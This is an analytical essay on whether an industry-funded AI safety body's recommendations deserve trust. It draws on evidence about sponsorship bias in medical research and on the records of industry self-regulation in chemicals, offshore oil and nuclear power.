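The Forum's documents may require little of its members because the science is young, or because the firms that fund the documents prefer it that way. Outsiders can't observe the motive, but evidence from other fields where companies pay for conclusions about their own products gives them reason to expect some bias. That evidence is much stronger for scientific studies than for recommendations.

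### The argument

The case against norms that an industry pays for has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The funders gain from lenient norms.
2. The funders can influence what the body recommends.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell when a recommendation is too lenient.
4. Outsiders should therefore give the body's recommendations less weight than the same words from an independent body.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. For example, influence does no harm if the funders want strict norms, and readers who can check a recommendation themselves don't need to know who paid for it.

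How much less weight an industry-funded body's endorsement deserves depends on how often the body would endorse a bad practice. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that three days of testing is enough. An independent body would endorse three days 90% of the time if it were enough and 30% of the time if it weren't, so its endorsement raises the regulator's confidence to 75%. An industry-funded body might endorse three days 95% of the time if it were enough and 70% of the time if it weren't, in which case its endorsement raises the regulator's confidence only to 58%.

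The discount almost disappears when the industry-funded body says something its funders dislike. If it concluded that three days was too short, the regulator's confidence would fall to 14%, compared with 12.5% if the independent body reached the same conclusion. Outsiders should therefore be sceptical when the Forum reassures them, but not when it criticises its members' practices. For example, the Forum has warned that developers who test one model at a time may miss risks from combining several, and this warning deserves nearly full weight.

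### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

Medicine has the best evidence on funding, because most clinical trial reports list who paid for the trial. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

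The review reports risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in company-sponsored studies as in the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results favour the product on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
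| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, then by the first ratio about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms are too few to show anything.

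Company-sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The authors concluded that the standard checks can't explain the difference in results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it "spins" them. For instance, a company could run a trial impeccably but compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

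Part of the effect may come from selection rather than bias. Sponsors weren't assigned at random, and companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. But selection doesn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies.

The pattern also appears in newer research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsors and found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that published their full protocol, the detailed plan for the study, were no less likely to favour the sponsor than trials that didn't.

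The evidence from nutrition research is less clear. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of probiotics and similar additions to infant formula and found no statistically significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) that declared other funding. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for effectiveness. With only 11 trials in the second group, the difference could easily be chance, so the review is weak evidence either way.

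### From research to recommendations

The closest medical equivalent to a Forum brief is a clinical guideline, which advises doctors on treating a condition. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found only twelve relevant studies. Most guidelines had authors with ties to industry, but researchers knew much less about how those ties affected the advice.

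*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the best later estimate, from a 2020 systematic review in which conflicts of interest were associated with favourable recommendations at a risk ratio of 1.26. The confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be larger than the effect found in research, or there could be none.

Rules against conflicts don't always work. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline in which most of the committee disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

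There are two reasons to expect more bias at the Forum than in medicine. A recommendation on how long to test a model is mostly a judgement, whereas a clinical trial can produce results its sponsor dislikes. The Forum also gets nearly all its income from the firms it advises, while conflicts of interest in medical guidelines often come from individual authors' outside income.

A drug company usually wants one thing from a trial, a good result for its product, whereas the Forum's six members compete, and a practice that is cheap for Google may be expensive for Amazon. A regulator therefore can't apply Cochrane's 27% to a Forum brief. The medical evidence is more useful as a guide to where to look for bias: the subjects the Forum chooses, what it compares a model with, and what it leaves out.

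### When firms want strict norms

The argument's first premise is false if firms gain from being strict. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) argue that when one firm's mistake can harm the others, the firms share a common property and may regulate themselves to protect it. In the US chemical industry, they found that an accident at one company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry created a new body to regulate itself. This is evidence that the body protected its members, but not direct evidence that it reduced accidents, since it could also have limited the damage by reassuring investors.

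*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to AI and compares the danger to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a rare event so widely publicized that it hurt the whole industry.

A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to support strict norms, but also a reason to break them. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of six firms $30 million a year, and each firm that adopted it would reduce the industry's expected losses from scandals by $60 million, or $10 million per firm. A firm acting alone would pay $30 million to save $10 million. If all six adopted the safeguard, each would pay $30 million and save $60 million. But each firm would do best if only the other five adopted it, because it would then save $50 million at no cost. So the firms would benefit from a strict norm, but only if someone made sure they all followed it.

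The firms would also want less safety than the public does. Suppose another safeguard costs each firm the same $30 million but saves it only $20 million even if all six adopt it, because most of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the industry. The firms would reject it however much it was worth to everyone else. The gap between what the firms and the public want is probably widest for the catastrophic risks the Forum concentrates on, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

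Self-interest can also produce norms that are strict in the wrong places. Large developers may gain from a requirement that they already meet and a smaller rival can't afford, so strictness isn't proof of good faith.

Shared danger doesn't guarantee effective self-regulation. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, studied the New York Clearing House Association, which Manhattan's commercial banks ran from 1853 to 1913. They argue that powerful members limited the association's ability to regulate by controlling who received its benefits. The nuclear industry also regulates itself, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* emphasises that federal regulators can revoke a nuclear operator's licence, and that the threat of tighter regulation may keep the industry's own system working. The United States has no comparable licence for AI developers.

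King thinks society needs collective self-regulation despite its flaws. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he says, "Firms can regulate where nations cannot," because firms operate across borders. This is a good reason to want companies to agree on norms, but it doesn't show that any particular set of norms is strict enough.

### Clubs and adverse selection

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash offer another reason why companies might accept demanding norms. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members meet costly standards and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't use. If careful firms can meet the standards more cheaply than careless ones, customers can learn something about a company from its decision to join.

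For example, a club's good name might be worth $10 million a year to each member. Meeting its standards costs a careful firm $4 million and a careless one $15 million. Only the careful firm gains by joining if inspectors check, but without inspections the careless firm can join, pay its dues and claim to comply without doing so.

This leads to adverse selection, in which a club attracts the companies it least wants because they gain the most from the protection its name gives them. As outsiders notice the careless members, the club's name loses value. Once it is worth only $3 million, the careful firm has no reason to spend $4 million meeting the standards, so it leaves or stops trying.

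Membership of the Forum is a weak signal by this test. The dues are too small to deter a careless developer, and the entry criteria don't test whether an applicant's safeguards work. Still, there is little sign so far that weak performers are rushing to join. The Forum has admitted only two companies besides its founders, and xAI, which has a poor record on publishing safety reports, is not a member.

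Existing members are more likely to cause trouble. A firm can relax its precautions after joining and keep the benefits of membership, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, four members have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, and the Forum has not announced any consequences.

### Separating money from control

Companies can pay for a body without controlling it, in which case the second premise fails. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. One group of plants continued to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies also checked the auditors' work. Reporting became more accurate under the new system, and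 pollution fell. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

An industry standard-setter can become more independent under pressure from a regulator, as happened in accounting. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the accounting profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write its standards, and that the committee remained "a club" for 25 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of its standard-setting board worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions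 now require the standards.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks AI companies need the same separation, because they have internal safety procedures but no independent party checks that they followed them. The accounting history supports this design, but it also suggests that an industry body may not give up control until a regulator withholds something the body wants.

Recent proposals for AI evaluators and auditors, the outside experts who test models or check companies' safety claims, separate money from control in similar ways:

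- *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.
- *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would give evaluators full editorial control and rule out payments that depend on the result.
- *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests keeping people with recent jobs at AI developers off the boards of private governance bodies.

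The Forum isn't an auditor, so it doesn't break any rule by falling short of these proposals. But its directors work for the firms it advises, and its staff have no published guarantee of editorial control.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor paid a fixed fee may still soften its findings because it wants more work or access to the company's next model. They note that other professions often worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. If the Forum's six members pay equal dues, each provides about 17% of its funding, and when their interests coincide on a question, they act as one client providing nearly 100%.

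Brundage and colleagues say the evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors is limited, so they don't recommend one. Some of them work for organisations that would benefit from greater demand for audits, which is a reason to scrutinise their proposals as closely as they want AI companies to be scrutinised. Their point about repeat business is still convincing despite this conflict of interest.

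The Forum depends on its member firms for access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. Even if a charity paid all of the Forum's bills, the Forum's staff would still need the firms' cooperation to learn how unreleased models behave.

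### Whether outsiders can detect leniency

The third premise is true of only some of the Forum's work. Anyone who obtains the Virology Capabilities Test can run it, and outside researchers will be able to compare their own ratings with a company's on the Forum's jailbreak scale. They can also compare the Forum's documents with independent ones on the same subject. For example, comparing the Forum's report on third-party assessments with the EU's code of practice makes it obvious how little the report requires.

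Leniency is much harder to detect when there is nothing to compare, such as when the Forum omits a subject. Even with detailed checklists and published trial reports, the experts in Cochrane's review couldn't find the source of the bias.

### What critics and defenders have written

CNN (2023) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the Forum "a vital step" towards advancing AI responsibly at its launch. CNN also noted that developers were uniting around voluntary measures just before lawmakers in the US and the EU were expected to push for binding ones. The timing is consistent with a wish to influence the law, but it doesn't prove one. Harrison Dupré mocked the idea in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* with the subheading "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" The Forum hadn't yet published any work that either side could cite.

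Brundage and colleagues include the Forum's statement of best practices among several "promising" developments in AI evaluation, but add that these lag behind the practices of older industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more critical, citing the Forum as an example of industry self-regulation, which it rates the weakest of four ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Self-regulation received the only three "Blocks" ratings, all for measures that need a trusted outsider to certify what a company reports. This is partly because the paper's definition of self-regulation excludes any industry arrangement with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, so the Forum could avoid this criticism by setting up such an arrangement.

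Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, gives the fullest defence of industry funding in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees. Thomas argues that such fees let a body pay market salaries and attract experts whom a government agency couldn't afford. He accepts that companies might capture the body, so that it serves them instead of the public, but says that every form of regulation has this problem.

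Some forms of industry funding have better protection against bias than others. Brokerage firms can't avoid FINRA's fees by leaving, most of its directors must be independent of the industry, and the SEC can reject its rules. Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA over whose interests it serves. Thomas says that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. His defence therefore applies to industry money under public supervision, which the Forum doesn't have.

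## How well have other industries' own safety bodies worked?

Chemical makers, oil companies and nuclear utilities have all funded and controlled their own safety bodies, as the Forum's members do. The nuclear body has the best record. It depends on its industry for money and directors as much as the Forum does, but it also inspects every member, and a government agency can close a plant that ignores the body's warnings. The chemical industry's programme did not require outside checks for more than a decade. Its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents. The oil association that wrote the industry's safety standards also lobbied against safety rules, and an official inquiry concluded that the lobbying had compromised the standards.

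### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American industry adopted it in October 1989. By then the industry badly needed a better reputation. The share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation. Jennifer Nash, who has compared environmental codes across industries, writes that trade associations have imposed such codes only where the public sees an industry as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

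The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the industry's main US trade association, ran Responsible Care. A handful of sulphuric acid producers founded the association in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. Chemical executives sat on its board. Its roughly 180 member companies paid for it and had to adopt Responsible Care as a condition of membership.

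Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Similarly, the Forum's advice on testing describes methods but sets no pass mark.

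Enforcement relied largely on trust, an approach that one of the association's board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for doing so.

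### Pollution and accidents among members

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, some in the programme and some not. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry, and tracked how each company's results changed from year to year.

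Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, which fits the theory of adverse selection, but there was no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

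The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. If there had been no figures for non-members, the association could have presented this as a success for Responsible Care. Lenox credited the cut mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But King and Lenox also suggested that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it and pushing them to improve.

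Their method had a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. If those that joined had plants that were unusually hard to clean up, the programme would look useless even if it helped. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's research, explains one way around this. If local regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, although nothing has changed there. By using outside influences like this to predict membership, researchers can separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining.

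*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, published by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in 2013, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain. The early version, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found an increase of 7% to 9%, and only in some calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

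The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year. This was a fall of 69.3%, which implies a drop from about 4.3 to about 1.3. Their presentation of this research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describes reportable work accidents as those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

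A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would save $180 million a year. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution makes a company more likely to join but doesn't itself affect accidents. This could be wrong. For example, a company under pressure over its emissions might replace old pipes and valves, and the new ones would also be less likely to explode. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but it is unclear by how much.

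The two results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary programme can teach companies to do what is already in their interest, but has more trouble getting them to give up profit for other people's benefit. If the same is true of AI, the Forum's members will follow its advice on protecting their models from theft more readily than any advice to delay a profitable release.

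The programme may also have done more for the industry's reputation than for the environment. Fewer accidents may explain some of the protection that Barnett and King found after the industry began to regulate itself. But King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of fixing it. Fishermen can't protect themselves this way, because publicity doesn't restore fish stocks.

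### What outside certification changed

The association responded to the criticism by telling the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

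Later research on compulsory third-party certification, which many people expected to fix the programme, is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, since serious accidents are rare.

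The certificate may have covered the wrong thing, because auditors who certify a management system check that a company sets targets, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. A company can do all of this without cutting its emissions. Similarly, if the Forum hired auditors to confirm that its members follow its reports, a developer could prove that it has a threshold, a test and a committee without proving that its safeguards work.

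The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it gives no figures for non-members, so these results can't show whether Responsible Care caused the improvement.

### Oil: the American Petroleum Institute

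The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the US oil and gas industry's main trade association and principal lobbyist. Its income comes from members' dues and from services such as selling standards and certifying equipment. It has written technical standards for decades, and the Department of the Interior, which oversees drilling in federal waters, has adopted many of them as regulations.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and starting an enormous oil spill. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and the chapter "Changing Business as Usual" in its final report examined API's two roles (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011).

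The commission accepted that API had great technical expertise but concluded that lobbying had compromised API's ability to set reliable standards for drilling safety. Industry officials had told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, instead of the industry's best practice. Because the government relied on API when it wrote its own rules, these weaknesses spread into federal regulation.

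Before the Macondo blowout, the government had no meaningful rules on how to cement a deepwater well, test the cement, or run the negative-pressure test, a basic check that oil and gas aren't leaking into the well. BP and its contractors made critical mistakes on both the cement and the pressure test.

API had also led the opposition to a proposed rule requiring every offshore operator to show that it had a complete system for managing safety and environmental risks. It preferred voluntary practices, although many of the same companies already worked under such a system in the North Sea. The US government required such systems only after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain did. API had also opposed changes to incident-reporting rules. The Forum's advice to define reportable AI incidents narrowly is a milder position on a similar question. In both cases, the companies that fund the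 body would have to write the reports.

From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. The commission blamed differences in regulation and company culture, since many of the same firms worked in both places. That explanation is reasonable, but the death rates don't measure how many deaths API's lobbying caused. The evidence that API's standards had declined also comes mainly from what industry officials told the commission, not from a systematic comparison with standards elsewhere. Their testimony is still persuasive because they were criticising their own association.

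API's failure suggests that better procedures alone would not make the Forum credible. The American National Standards Institute accredits API's standards programme, so API has formal rules on voting and objections that the Forum lacks. API still published standards that nearly everyone could meet. The commission thought API's reliance on consensus was part of the problem and called API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution".

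### The Center for Offshore Safety

The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute independent of API. The institute's own staff and experts on loan from the companies would audit each operator, and operators might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The institute would draw on the best standards in the world, including API's.

In 2011 the industry created a new body, the Center for Offshore Safety, but API set it up as part of its own organisation. In *Compromised API set for key safety role*, the campaign group Oil Change International had already objected to giving API the job, pointing to the commission's finding about API's conflicting roles.

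The Center does more than API did before the disaster. It helps companies with their safety management systems, collects incident data from its members, and accredits the outside firms that audit offshore operators. The Forum does considerably less checking than this. But a company can drill in the Gulf without joining the Center, and the Center's parent organisation still lobbies on the rules that govern its members. The Center's effect on accidents is hard to measure because the government introduced stricter rules at about the same time.

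The Forum has one advantage over the Center in that it isn't part of a lobbying organisation. But its member firms all lobby for themselves, and a director who works in policy could represent a company to Congress and discuss the Forum's next brief on the same day.

### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards but said the industry must also set and police its own. That December, partly in the hope of avoiding tougher regulation, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose stated purpose is to promote excellence in running nuclear plants.

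*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the first in-depth account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) changed the nuclear industry. Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. He calls the utilities hostages of each other because an accident at the worst plant could have ended the business for all of them.

INPO does not look independent on paper, because its directors are senior executives of the utilities, mostly chief executives, and the utilities fund it according to how many reactors they own. But it has much more money than the Forum, with a budget of $99 million in 2010, or nearly $1 million for each of the 104 American reactors, compared with the Forum's revenue of $3.0 million in the year to June 2025. INPO had about 400 employees and paid them as much as the utilities would, so it could hire people who knew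 as much as those they inspected. According to Rees, the board has rarely overruled the staff.

The presidential commission on the oil spill studied INPO closely as a possible model. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how this worked:

1. INPO put together a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only.
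2. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. It looked at maintenance, training and equipment, and watched how operators handled simulated events.
3. The inspectors wrote their report over the next week or two and discussed it with INPO's president.
4. The plant responded in writing with a plan for correcting each problem, and INPO followed up more closely on plants that performed badly.

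INPO also gave every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president told the utilities' chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting. About 40% of sites received a 1 and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it to the others in the room. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

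This put a lot of pressure on weak performers, because the people in the room understood the problems and knew that an accident at one plant could hurt all of them. They could also lend staff to a struggling plant. The Forum has published nothing to suggest that it grades its members or that one chief executive ever has to explain a bad result to the other five.

Poor grades also meant higher insurance premiums. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see INPO's ratings and charged the best sites less. A utility that left INPO had to tell the insurer and explain how it would obtain equally good oversight. No utility had ever left, and the insurer would probably have considered cancelling its coverage if one had.

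The insurance covers losses at the plant itself, such as damaged equipment and decontamination costs, while federal law limits what an operator owes the public after an accident. The premiums therefore encourage a utility to protect its own property. This works fairly well for a nuclear plant, because keeping the reactor intact also protects the neighbours. It would work less well for an AI developer, whose computers could be undamaged after its model helped someone attack a power grid.

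### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. The NRC licenses every reactor and has full-time inspectors at every plant. INPO met with the agency four times a year to discuss trends, and told it about serious problems at particular sites. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which INPO could call on if a utility refused to cooperate.

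The best-known example is Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers sleeping on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, so it sent more letters and arranged more inspections. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

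INPO helped to remove the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, a member company that helped fund it. This is strong evidence that industry money doesn't always make a safety body timid. But the removal came more than three years after the first reports, and INPO needed the NRC's power to close the plant. As long as the reactors kept running, the company had been able to give its peers unsatisfactory answers.

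The industry's results improved while INPO was at work. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the industry cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level, according to the commission. It's hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing, because the NRC was also regulating the plants and operators were learning from experience. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in concentrated industries, where almost all the firms join a programme at once. The case that INPO improved safety is therefore plausible and detailed, but statistically weaker than the case that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

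### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO keeps its assessments confidential, arguing that plant employees talk more freely to inspectors when their words won't be published. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his allies fought for years to obtain INPO's reports from the NRC. They lost in 1993, when the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that the agency could withhold the reports.

People close to the industry have also asked for more openness. A review that the utilities commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry rejected only that recommendation. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, said that chronic poor performers should be named publicly and face the threat of losing their insurance.

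Secrecy matters less when someone outside the industry can see the results. The NRC can read INPO's assessments at the plants and compare them with its own inspections. The Forum has not announced any comparable government access to its confidential information exchange.

The nuclear system missed a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, despite its inspections and a strong regulator. According to the NRC, workers making repairs on 5 March 2002 found that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water at that spot. If the lining had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the operators would have had to rely on emergency systems to cool the fuel.

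The NRC's investigators concluded that the damage was preventable. The NRC explains in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the agency, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they already knew from other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987, and photographs from 2000 showed rust and boric acid on the vessel at Davis-Besse. INPO had therefore failed at one of its main jobs, which was to make sure that utilities learned from one another's experience.

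At a Senate hearing in 2004, the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, said Davis-Besse's owner "did not meet its own standards of safety culture". But he resisted a general regulation on safety culture because he thought it would involve the agency in managing the plants. Later that year INPO published safety culture principles for the whole industry. Principles can remind people to ask questions, but Davis-Besse's owner already had standards and failed to follow them. Industry and government inspectors had also missed the problem, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

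### The Forum beside the other three

| | The Forum | Responsible Care | API and the Center for Offshore Safety | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separation from lobbying** | Partial: it says it doesn't lobby, but it advises governments and several directors work in policy | None: the industry's trade association runs it | None: API lobbies, and the Center is part of API | Yes: other organisations lobby for the industry |
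| **Inspection** | None that it has published | Self-assessment at first; outside audits later | The Center relies on outside audits of safety management systems | A team visited every site about once every two years |
| **Sanctions** | No published rule for suspending or expelling members | Expulsion is possible, but the association had used it on nobody by 2000 | Limited: companies can drill without joining the Center | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher premiums and reports to the regulator |
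| **Outside certification** | None | Compulsory from 2005, with no clear effect on emissions or accidents | The Center accredits the auditors | No separate certifier, but the NRC does its own inspections |
| **A regulator behind it** | No US agency licenses frontier models | The EPA and others regulate the plants, but did not enforce the codes | The Interior Department, which relied heavily on API's standards | The NRC, which can close a plant |

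All these bodies depend on their industries for money and leadership, so that dependence can't explain why INPO has done better. INPO combines inspection, peer pressure, financial penalties and a strong regulator, and we can't tell from one success which of these mattered most. Responsible Care's experience suggests that outside certification isn't enough by itself. Having a regulator isn't enough either, because the EPA regulated chemical plants throughout the 1990s. The NRC made more difference to INPO than the EPA did to Responsible Care because it acted on INPO's warnings about particular plants.

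King similarly writes in the article for the Tuck School of Business that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially.

A weak voluntary programme may also persuade a government to do less. The commission gives two examples. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market. The EPA held back from regulating toxic coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In both cases officials had less chance of foreseeing the disaster, though neither example proves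 that regulation would have prevented it.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

A nuclear plant stays in one place and changes slowly, so INPO's inspectors could return after two years and find mostly the same equipment. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced its best model several times. An AI version of INPO would have to test models before each important release and keep monitoring them afterward. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, raised a similar objection in 2010, telling the commission that his companies were constantly moving to new places and using new technology. The commission still recommended inspections, starting with the riskiest wells.

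Competition is a bigger obstacle. When the utilities founded INPO, most were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so a utility lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI companies sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Google would have good reason to refuse an inspection by engineers on loan from OpenAI. The Forum could use its own staff or independent testers instead, but it would need to hire more people at salaries that compete with its members'.

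Success is also much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data for thousands of plants and still called some of their results uncertain. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of how often models help with dangerous tasks or how close they have come to causing a disaster.

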